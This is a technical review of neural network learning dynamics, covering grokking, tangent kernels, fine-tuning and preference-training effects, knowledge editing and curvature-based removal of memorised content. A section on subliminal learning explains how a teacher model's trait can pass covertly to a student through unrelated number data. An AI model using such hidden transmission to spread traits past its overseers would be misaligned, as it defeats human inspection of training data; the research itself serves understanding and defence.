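Many grokking experiments use weight decay, which prevents the training error from reaching zero. A linear model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can make generalisation arrive after memorisation. The output is 2u + v on example A and 2u on example B, so u is the weight on a feature that both examples have, and v is the weight on a feature that only A has. Both targets are 1, and the model trains only on A, with squared loss. It starts with u = 0 and v = 1, which fits A perfectly but gives an output of 0 on B. Without weight decay, training would leave these weights unchanged.

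We now add weight decay with λ = 0.01 and use a learning rate of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks v, so A's output drops slightly below its target. The gradient of A's loss then pushes both weights up, u twice as much as v. A's error soon settles at about −0.002, where the two effects balance.

| Steps on A | u | v | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
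| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.79 |

The error on A is tiny, but it has the same sign at every step, so its effects on u add up. If an output above 0.5 counts as correct, the prediction on B becomes correct just before step 1,000, even though the weights change smoothly. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles it. Pope noticed a similar pattern in a real network, where the test loss began to fall thousands of steps before the training loss fell any further.

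K(A,B) stays at 4 in this example, so grokking can happen without any change in the tangent kernel. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that this also holds for larger linear models, and points out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore can't show whether a network has learned new features.

### Circuit efficiency

In the linear example, training reduces u² + v² from 1 to 0.2 while A's output barely changes. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by this kind of reduction in parameter size. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small parameters. On their account, grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay then shifts it towards the circuit that needs a smaller parameter norm (the length of the vector of weights).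 They simulated two fixed circuits of adjustable strength. The simulated network never generalised when they made the general circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally quick to learn.

If this account is right, there should be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store more with every added example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule doesn't need to change. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, but networks that had learned the general rule did not.

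They then took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, this size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the critical size, some networks only partly generalised. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least 6 ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%.

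Varma and colleagues made these predictions before they ran the experiments, which strongly supports the account for networks trained with weight decay. But networks can also grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that gradient descent may similarly tend towards efficient circuits without it.

The weights also don't have to shrink to a particular size before a network can generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm at a multiple ρ of the value at which grokking normally occurs. The networks generalised at norms above and below that value, but the delay grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect because training soon restored their norm.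 These results are compatible with circuit efficiency, since training can still shift weight norm from one circuit to another while the total stays fixed. They also help explain why other studies reviewed in the paper found grokking in networks whose norm was rising.

### When the tangent kernel changes

Weight decay could improve the output on B in the linear example because the model had a suitable shared feature from the start. In modular addition, an untrained network has no such feature. Networks for this task often receive each number as a vector with a single 1. The inputs for 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 are then orthogonal, so the activation term for this pair is zero at the first layer even though the answers are the same. With random weights, later layers connect the pair no more strongly, on average, than a pair with different answers.

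*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that, because of this symmetry, any network whose kernel stays fixed has a large squared error over all the pairs in modular addition. The paper conjectures that accuracy remains low too. A network has to change its kernel to generalise.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a change from lazy to rich training causes the delay. In lazy training, the network fits the data with features that barely move from their initial values, whereas in rich training the features change. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a two-layer network learning a polynomial, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network first fitted the training data with its initial features and found a general solution later, when the training loss was already low. The length of the delay depended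 on how well the initial features suited the task and on how fast the features could change, which Kumar and colleagues controlled by scaling the network's output.

Pracher and colleagues combine weight decay and kernel change in one theory. Put the tangent kernel for every pair of training outputs into a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of changes in the outputs, called a kernel direction here, and its eigenvalue Λ gives how strongly gradient steps move the outputs in that pattern. The theory covers networks in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^D. With the squared loss and a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target that remains as error in each direction is

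Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

In the linear example, D = 1 and Λ = 5, which gives the error of 0.002. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has D = 2. If λ = 0.01, its relative error is 0.2% in a direction with Λ = 10 and 17% in one with Λ = 0.1. Weight decay therefore leaves the largest relative errors in the patterns that the network's current features represent worst.

These errors then change the kernel. Let σ be the error in one direction, measured as output minus target. For the two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues simplify the dynamics to

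rate of change of Λ ≈ −aσ − 2λΛ

Here, *a* measures how strongly the error affects the kernel. When the output is too low, σ is negative and the first term strengthens the direction, while weight decay weakens it. A direction unrelated to the target fades because no lasting error sustains it. The theory assumes that *a* is positive and that generalisation starts when Λ passes a chosen threshold. It therefore explains how fast the kernel grows better than it explains why that growth helps with unseen examples.

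Pracher and colleagues trained networks on modular addition over an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decay strengths λ. When weight decay was weak, the delay before generalisation was proportional to 1/(ηλ), but the linear example has the same timing. The kernel's behaviour is more informative, because it kept changing after training accuracy had reached its maximum and became better suited to the task.

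Lin examined this change in detail in the network that learned addition modulo 29. Such a network adds using waves such as cos(2πk(a + b)/29), at different frequencies k. Such a wave has the same value for 3 + 4 and 2 + 5, so a kernel built from these waves connects pairs with the same answer. A step on one pair can then lower the loss on the other.

The 56 strongest kernel directions matched waves in a or b alone, both before and after training. After training, the next 56 matched waves in a + b and a − b, scoring 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The match with the a + b waves was poor at first and improved throughout training, fastest near epoch 75, when test accuracy began to rise. Lin found a similar match in a one-layer transformer, at the few frequencies the model used.

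The timing alone doesn't prove that the kernel change causes generalisation, because both could result from the growth of the same circuit. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by adding a training objective that imposes a structure on the network's representations. This objective made networks generalise up to 2.75 times sooner when it imposed the task's true structure, but prevented them from generalising when it imposed a wrong structure with the same strength.

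The switch from lazy to rich training is more gradual than those names suggest. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured the final layer separately from the representation that feeds into it, on modular addition and two other tasks. The representation improved gradually from early in training, but the final layer fitted the training examples faster. Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits and concluded that an unusual training set-up had first damaged the representation, so the late rise in accuracy was mostly a recovery from that damage.

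Weight decay may also remove parts of the network that are no longer needed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking in three stages, during which weight decay prunes frequencies that are not part of the solution.

### Loss scale, network scale and spectral position

The tangent kernel also changes in networks that don't grok. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measured the consequences in language and image models by splitting the squared length of the gradient, which is the first-order fall in loss per unit of learning rate. Let p be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every output in a batch, and K the kernel matrix for those outputs. The gradient's squared length is then

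‖g‖² = pᵀKp = Σ_k Λ_k (p·q_k)²

where q_k is the kth kernel direction, scaled to length 1, and Λ_k is its eigenvalue. Taking out the total size of p and the sum of the eigenvalues gives three factors:

- loss scale: ‖p‖²
- network scale: Σ_k Λ_k
- spectral position: Σ_k [(p·q_k)² / ‖p‖²] × [Λ_k / Σ_j Λ_j]

The loss scale measures the remaining error. The network scale is the sum of the squared lengths of all the output gradients, and measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. The spectral position, which lies between 0 and 1, is the average of each kernel direction's share of the total strength, weighted by how much of the error lies in that direction.

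Consider a kernel with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

| Stage of training | Loss scale | Network scale | Spectral position | ‖g‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 in both directions | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Error of 1 in the weak direction only | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same error, with both eigenvalues five times larger | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |

The error shrinks nine times faster in the strong direction than in the weak one, so after a while most of the remaining error is in the weak direction. The gradient becomes much smaller and learning slows. If the features change so that the outputs respond more strongly to the parameters, the gradient grows again, even though the error still lies in the weaker direction.

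The split also applies to g_A·g_B, when the step uses one batch and the loss is measured on another. The spectral position can then be negative, which means interference. If each batch is a single example and the network has one output, the spectral position is exactly the gradient cosine. The network scale and spectral position together therefore describe the effect of the tangent kernel. The earlier split divides this kernel by layer into gradient-alignment and activation terms.

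Building the kernel matrix for a language model would take far too much computation. Nikolaou and colleagues instead calculated the gradient product, the loss scale and an estimate of the network scale, and obtained the spectral position by division. They estimated that this added 27–39% to the computation in their main experiments. They applied the method to Llama-style models with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters trained on short stories, and to smaller models that predicted the next pixel in images from CIFAR-5M, a collection of millions of generated images resembling those in CIFAR-10.

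In both settings, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones, which also reached lower losses. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that larger models can keep learning from weaker kernel directions, an ability they call spectral reach. The same ordering appeared in image classifiers, including ones set up so that features changed at the same rate at every width.

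The network scale grew during training and offset about a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position. The product of the two still declined, so the growth slowed the loss of gradient without preventing it. When only the last layer of a randomly initialised model was trained, the kernel could not change and the network scale stayed constant. This supports the idea that feature learning helps to sustain progress, although the experiments did not test it by controlling the network scale directly.

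A model can have a low spectral position without learning fine details. In the earlier "tea" and "coffee" example, a model that predicts perfectly has nothing left to learn, and its gradients cancel over a batch with the right proportions of the two words, so the spectral position is zero. As a model improves, more of its remaining error is unavoidable in this way, which could explain part of the fall in spectral position and part of the difference between model sizes. When Nikolaou and colleagues calculated the kernel directions explicitly for one text in a model with 3.8 million parameters, they found that the error shifted only moderately towards weaker directions.

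These models saw each training example once, and their training and test losses followed similar trends, so the measurements do not explain the delay in grokking. The measurements do show that kernel growth can partly offset a shrinking gradient in ordinary training too. The split describes a plain gradient step, but the models were trained with AdamW.

### Where the fixed-kernel theory fails

The formula for the cross-example effect still holds when the kernel changes, but a changing kernel undermines the stronger theory that the initial kernel determines the whole of training. That theory can't explain generalisation in modular addition. It also predicts that the network's scale stays constant, but Nikolaou and colleagues did not find this when they trained all the layers of their models.

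The theory's predictions can be poor even for very wide networks, which should suit it best. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer, trained on simulated data, with regression using the corresponding fixed kernels. If the theory held, the two methods would make nearly the same predictions.

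| Hidden layers | Average error of the network | Average error with the original fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.063 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large. Adding a layer reduced them by 7% but hardly changed the kernel method's error. The theory assumes that training continues indefinitely with infinitely small steps, whereas these networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate. Some of the gap may therefore come from stopping too early rather than from changes in the kernel, which the experiment did not measure.

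## How does fine-tuning on one response change the others?

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, often to teach it how to respond to requests. A gradient step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of other responses, both to the same question and to different ones. Some of these changes depend on how similarly the model processes the two texts, and others occur because probabilities have to sum to one.

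### The split for log-probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities π, so that the log-probability of token i is

log π_i = z_i − log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this to estimate how a step on prompt A changes the log-probabilities of all the possible next tokens on prompt B:

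change in log π_B ≈ −η 𝒜_B K(B,A) G_A

- G_A is A's error vector, the derivative of its loss with respect to its logits.
- K(B,A) is the tangent kernel matrix, with B's logits in its rows. Multiplying G_A by −ηK gives the change in B's logits.
- 𝒜_B is the matrix I − 1π_Bᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by π_B, from the change in each logit.

This is the earlier formula for several outputs, rewritten. The row of 𝒜_B for B's correct token is minus the derivative of B's loss with respect to its logits, so 𝒜 and G supply the two halves of the loss-derivative term. K contains the gradient-alignment and activation terms of every layer. The new form also shows what happens to the incorrect tokens.

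Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on prompt A. We train it to answer "yes", so G_A = (0.5 − 1, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Let η = 0.1 and let K be the identity matrix, as it would be if we trained only the last layer and its activation term were 1.

| Token | Probability on B | Change in logit | Estimated change in log-probability | Exact change |
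|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.061 | +0.0605 |
| no | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.019 | −0.0195 |
| maybe | 0.3 | −0.02 | −0.009 | −0.0095 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.011, and subtracting it from each change gives the fourth column. If the correct answer to B is "no", the step raises B's loss by about 0.019. If the model had already given "yes" a probability of 0.98 on B and split the rest equally among the other answers, the same logit changes would have raised the log-probability of "yes" by only 0.0015.

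A response usually has many tokens. During fine-tuning, the model receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, so each position acts as a separate prompt consisting of the question and the response so far. The effects of all the trained positions add up. K now depends on the responses as well as the questions, so we can use it to study how training on one response affects another response to the same question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the split to study why models refuse harmless requests, and avoids the sum by considering only the first token.

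### Which responses rise together?

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, where each question has a preferred and a rejected response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains only on the preferred response. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training questions.

| Response | Log-probability during supervised fine-tuning |
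|---|---|
| Preferred response to this question | Rises throughout |
| Preferred response to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Rejected response, or a ChatGPT rephrasing of the preferred one | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Preferred response to a question not in the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Preferred response with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

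Their explanation is that training on one response pulls up the probability of similar responses through K, while the softmax pushes down the probability of everything else. Shuffled text gets almost no pull because it is unlike normal English. They propose that some responses rise and then fall because the pull fades as the model fits its training data and G shrinks. But the push also comes from G, so a smaller G should weaken both. The direction of G probably changes as well. Early errors may include features that all the responses share, such as a conversational style, whereas later errors are more specific to each response.

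Ren and Sutherland base their explanation of some hallucinations on the second row of the table. The model never trained on that response as an answer to this question, yet the response became more likely, evidently because the model trained on it with its own question. They suggest that a fine-tuned model may therefore answer one question with phrases or facts from the response to another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and they measured probabilities rather than false statements. The response to the other question remained much less likely than the correct one, so the model would almost never give it in full. Showing that the model borrows individual facts would require checking what it writes.

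Training on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a response raised the likelihood of other text written by ChatGPT more than that of the original response, even when the other text had a different meaning. A reader would judge the original response to be more similar to the rephrasing.

### Preference training can lower both responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both responses, y⁺ (preferred) and y⁻ (rejected). Its loss is

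−log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and π_ref gives the probabilities from a fixed copy of the model, usually saved before this stage. Let *a* be the value of σ. A step pulls up y⁺ as supervised fine-tuning would and pushes down y⁻ in the opposite way, with both effects multiplied by β(1 − a). As the model learns to separate the pair, *a* approaches 1 and both effects shrink.

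The loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Ren and Sutherland observed this in all the models they tested. The likelihood of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of the rejected response, and the same was true of their rephrasings, as the similarity account predicts. But almost every response they tracked became less likely, including unrelated ones, and similarity to the rejected response seemed too weak to explain such a broad decline.

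The missing probability went to the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. In supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, the log-probability of the trained response rose from −130 to −90.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax and occurs even in a model with a single linear layer. A step that reduces the probability of token y lowers its logit by c(1 − π_y), where c is the size of the step, and raises the logit of every other token i by cπ_i. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest logit increase.

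The table shows the exact result for c = 1, with the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" in that order.

| Before | Token pushed down | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | maybe | 0.78, 0.22, 0.002 |
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | yes | 0.57, 0.42, 0.011 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | maybe | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

In the first row, the step pushed down "maybe", which had a probability of only 0.01, but it raised the probability of "yes" by about 0.08. Nearly all of that increase came from "no", which the step did not target. Pushing down a likely token, as in the second row, raises the probability of both alternatives.

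For a small step, the split gives a simple condition. A token i other than y becomes more likely if

π_i + π_y > Σ_j π_j²

The right-hand side is large when the model is confident. Only a high-probability token can meet the condition if y is unlikely, but many other tokens can if y is likely. Ren and Sutherland proved that a step of any size makes y less likely and the most likely other token more likely. In a simulation with 50 classes, they lowered the probability of a class that started at about 10⁻⁵. The most likely class gained probability, and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

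DPO often creates these conditions, because people or other models wrote the rejected responses and the model being trained may assign them very low probability. This could be one reason preference training works better with responses sampled from the model itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that process both images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", for which the factor 1 − a often doesn't shrink the gradient enough.

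However, the pull on y⁺ can cancel the squeezing. At the first token where two responses differ, the model has received the same text for both, so the terms involving π are identical in the two gradients and cancel. Suppose "no" is preferred and "maybe" is rejected in the first row of the table. A combined step raises the logit of "no" by 1, lowers that of "maybe" by 1, and leaves "yes" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.53 and 0.002, so the preferred token gains. At later tokens, the preceding text differs between the responses, so the cancellation is incomplete and squeezing can occur. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction of the two effects to future work.

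They also tested a remedy for squeezing. If it is worst for unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it, so they first ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses, then ordinary DPO. The most likely tokens then gained less probability, and other responses lost it more slowly. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way.

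| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The change from losing before DPO to winning afterwards fits the explanation. But the remedy also doubled the number of supervised fine-tuning examples and meant that the pairs were less well separated when DPO began, so reduced squeezing may not account for all of the improvement.

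### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples several answers to each question and scores them. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The update pushes each token's probability up if its answer has a positive weight and down if the weight is negative.

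*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of single updates on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, the researchers restored the original model, sampled eight answers, took one GRPO step and calculated how much the log-probability of each correct answer changed. Some correct answers gained very little, and others became less likely. When the researchers left the incorrect answers out of the update, the gains were much larger, often several times as large.

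Similarity between the incorrect and correct answers seems to be a better explanation here than squeezing an unlikely answer, because the model had just produced the incorrect answers itself. On the questions with the smallest gains, the incorrect answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Pushing down such an answer also pushes down the correct steps it contains.

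Deng, Ren and colleagues make this precise in a theoretical analysis that assumes the network can produce any final hidden states. Under this assumption, the effect of an incorrect answer on a correct one includes the last layer's double sum over pairs of tokens. Each term multiplies a factor that compares prediction errors by one that compares hidden states. The sign is reversed because the step makes the incorrect answer less likely.

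The researchers used this sum to find the tokens in incorrect answers that most harmed correct ones, and reduced the penalty on them. This improved results on mathematics tests for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Removing all negative gradients lowered one model's average performance by 1.3% compared with leaving them in, and on some questions the correct answers gained more with the negative gradients than without them.

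*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis with an influence score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in models that use search tools. It shows mathematically that the problem is worse when incorrect answers have hidden states similar to those of correct answers, and when the model assigns the incorrect answers low probability, which produces larger errors. The similarity and softmax effects can therefore occur together.

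### How stable is K?

The split describes one step, but most of these experiments run for thousands of steps. To apply it to them, Ren and Sutherland assume that the *relative* influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable during training. This is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel, because K can grow or shrink as long as it connects A most strongly to the same examples.

They tested the assumption directly on handwritten digits by calculating K for pairs drawn from 200 images over 1,000 epochs. The overall size of K changed considerably, but the ranking of the digits was fairly stable after the first few dozen epochs. For example, 4s and 9s continued to influence each other strongly.

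Calculating K for a language model would have been too expensive, so they used a bound:

‖change in log π_B‖² / (‖𝒜_B‖² ‖G_A‖²) ≤ η² ‖K(B,A)‖²

The left-hand side was relatively stable in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But it gives only a lower bound on the size of K and no information about its direction, so K could change size, or switch from helping an example to harming it, without affecting the left-hand side. Ren and Sutherland therefore also tracked the average change in log-probability, which was relatively stable too. That measurement includes the effects of 𝒜 and G, so it doesn't isolate K.

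*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect stability when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. It studies methods that train a small number of parameters, and shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel. Longer training without such a penalty has no similar guarantee.

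### Do edited facts change related facts?

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model. If an edit changes the model's answer about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, its answer about his language should also change from English to Arabic. Researchers call these related changes ripple effects. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that editing methods usually changed the target fact over 90% of the time, but struggled to reach 50% on even simple related facts.

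The table shows how well the gradient cosine between the original fact and a related one predicts the ripple effect. It gives the correlation between the cosine and three measures of success on the related fact, after edits with ROME and MEMIT. Both methods locate the weights thought to store a fact and modify them.

| Model and method | Share of answers correct | Gain in log-probability | Gain divided by the edited fact's gain |
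|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME, recent facts | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The first two measures support the prediction. In the last column, three correlations are close to zero, but their rank correlations are between 0.46 and 0.64. A few extreme ratios, caused by dividing by small gains, could explain the difference. The data also form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues interpret as successful and unsuccessful edits. The cosine may therefore separate these groups better than it predicts the size of a change within either one.

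Some logically wrong changes were also predictable from gradients. After the DiCaprio edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, although the paper's abstract associates such failures with low gradient similarity. When asked about his language, the models also tended to answer "Syria", and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradient similarities between Chinese and English were near zero, and edits rarely transferred between the two languages. Gradient similarity reflects which facts share parameters, whether or not one follows from the other.

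Qin and colleagues note that they established only a correlation. The cosine is also an imperfect version of the first-order estimate, because these editing methods don't take a plain gradient step on the fact. A more direct test would use the dot product of the related answer's gradient and the edit's actual change to the parameters.

### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also transmit a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In the experiments that introduced subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of cats, generate number sequences, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that students sometimes acquired the trait, even producing replies such as "Purrfect!", although the data contained no mention of cats.

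According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher moves in a direction aligned with the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs.

The cross-example effect shows why. Suppose a network has one output, and the teacher takes a single step on example B with learning rate η_T. To first order, this changes its output on an unrelated input x by −η_T L′_B K(x,B). The student still has the original parameters. If it trains to match the teacher's output on x with the squared loss, its error is η_T L′_B K(x,B), and a step on that error changes the student's loss on B by

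−η η_T (L′_B)² K(x,B)²

The tangent kernel appears twice, once when the teacher's step on B changes its output on x, and again when the student's step on x changes its output on B. The two factors multiply to give a square, which can't be negative, so to first order the student's loss on B falls or stays the same, whatever x is. In the two-layer example, K between the inputs of A and B was 3. If the teacher takes a step on B with a learning rate of 0.01, its output on A's input rises by about 0.03. A student that takes one step towards that output with the same learning rate lowers its loss on B by about 0.0009, without using B or A's original target. The loss would fall by the same amount if K were −3.

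This argument requires a shared starting point, small steps, and a student that matches the teacher's numerical outputs. It guarantees only the direction of the effect, which may be tiny, or zero if K(x,B) is zero. It also covers everything the teacher learned from its step, so it can't show that a particular trait will transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits can increase in the student along with the teacher's own trait.

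*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to an experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs that its training ignores. The student trains only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. The two kinds of output use separate weights in the last layer, so the effect must pass through the layers below. In a one-step analysis, the paper derives a matrix version of the squared kernel and shows that a small number of ghost outputs limits what can pass through. When the teacher takes many steps, its other training examples add terms that can be negative, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

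The language-model experiments also differ from the theorem in that the student usually trains on sampled tokens, not the teacher's full probabilities. Most of those tokens may contain little information about the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that transfer depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal.

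Many teachers get their trait from a prompt, so their parameters don't change and the theorem doesn't directly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a connection by showing that the student learns a steering vector (a vector added to the model's internal activations) aligned with the teacher's. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing its bias, so a prompted teacher may behave approximately like a copy of the student with slightly different parameters. According to the paper, earlier work had not explained why some traits transfer and others don't.

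Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires a shared starting point. Li and colleagues call it a "strict prerequisite" in their digit experiments. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between language models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. It also finds that transfer doesn't require low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that are often trained in place of the full model.

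The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so these results don't contradict it. If the two models start from different parameters, K(x,B)² becomes the product of the teacher's kernel and the student's, and this product can be negative. Similar pretraining might make the two kernels agree in sign often enough for a trait to transfer anyway. Measuring both kernels on the same pairs of texts would test this.

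## Can the terms be used to find and remove memorised content?

The activation and gradient-alignment terms compare vectors from two examples at a time. Averaging those vectors over a whole dataset shows how heavily the data use each direction in a layer's weights. When researchers removed the little-used directions from trained networks, the networks reproduced much less of their training data, but language models also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts. Training a network from the start to keep memorised text in known neurons has separated memorisation from other abilities more cleanly.

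### Averaging the two factors

For one input to a linear layer, the gradient is the outer product of the backpropagated error δ and the activation vector a. If the weights move slightly in a direction that is the outer product of two unit vectors, u and v, the example's loss changes at the rate (u·δ)(v·a). The average of this rate squared over a dataset is the Fisher information in that direction. When the loss is a negative log-probability, the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the average loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Researchers sample the labels from the model's own predictions, so the data need no labels.

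A full table of the Fisher information has one entry for every pair of weights. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs mentioned earlier, that is about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks, replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

average of (u·δ)²(v·a)² ≈ (uᵀM_δ u)(vᵀM_a v)

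Here M_a is the average of aaᵀ and M_δ is the average of δδᵀ. For the same layer, these two matrices together have about 10 million entries. K-FAC assumes that layers are independent of each other and that, within a layer, the activations are independent of the backpropagated gradients (*AI Engram*, 2026).

The second assumption can fail badly. Suppose half the examples have v·a = 1 and u·δ = 0, and the other half have v·a = 0 and u·δ = 1. The product (v·a)(u·δ) is zero for every example, so the true curvature in this direction is zero, but K-FAC estimates it as ½ × ½ = ¼.

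### Sharp for one example, flat for the dataset

Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights or the input disrupts the model's recall. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised content in the directions of lowest curvature. These are compatible because the first concerns the loss on one example and the second the average loss on many.

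Suppose each of 100 examples has a gradient with a component of 1 along a direction they all share and a component of 3 along a private direction, orthogonal to all the others. The loss on a single example has a curvature of 9 along its private direction and 1 along the shared one. The loss averaged over all 100 examples still has a curvature of 1 along the shared direction, but only 9/100 = 0.09 along each private direction.

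The average dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel", but the average is taken over squares, which can't cancel. Low curvature alone doesn't identify memorisation, because directions that no example uses and directions that serve a rare but general skill also have low curvature.

### Removing low-curvature directions

The editing procedure has four steps:

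1. Run the model on sample text, about 20 million tokens for the language models, and calculate M_a and M_δ for each weight matrix to be edited.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, gives a weight direction, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates its curvature.
3. Write the weight matrix as a weighted sum of these directions.
4. Keep the directions with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the weights on the rest to zero.

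For example, if M_δ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and M_a has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total curvature requires only the first direction, and keeping 75% requires the first two.

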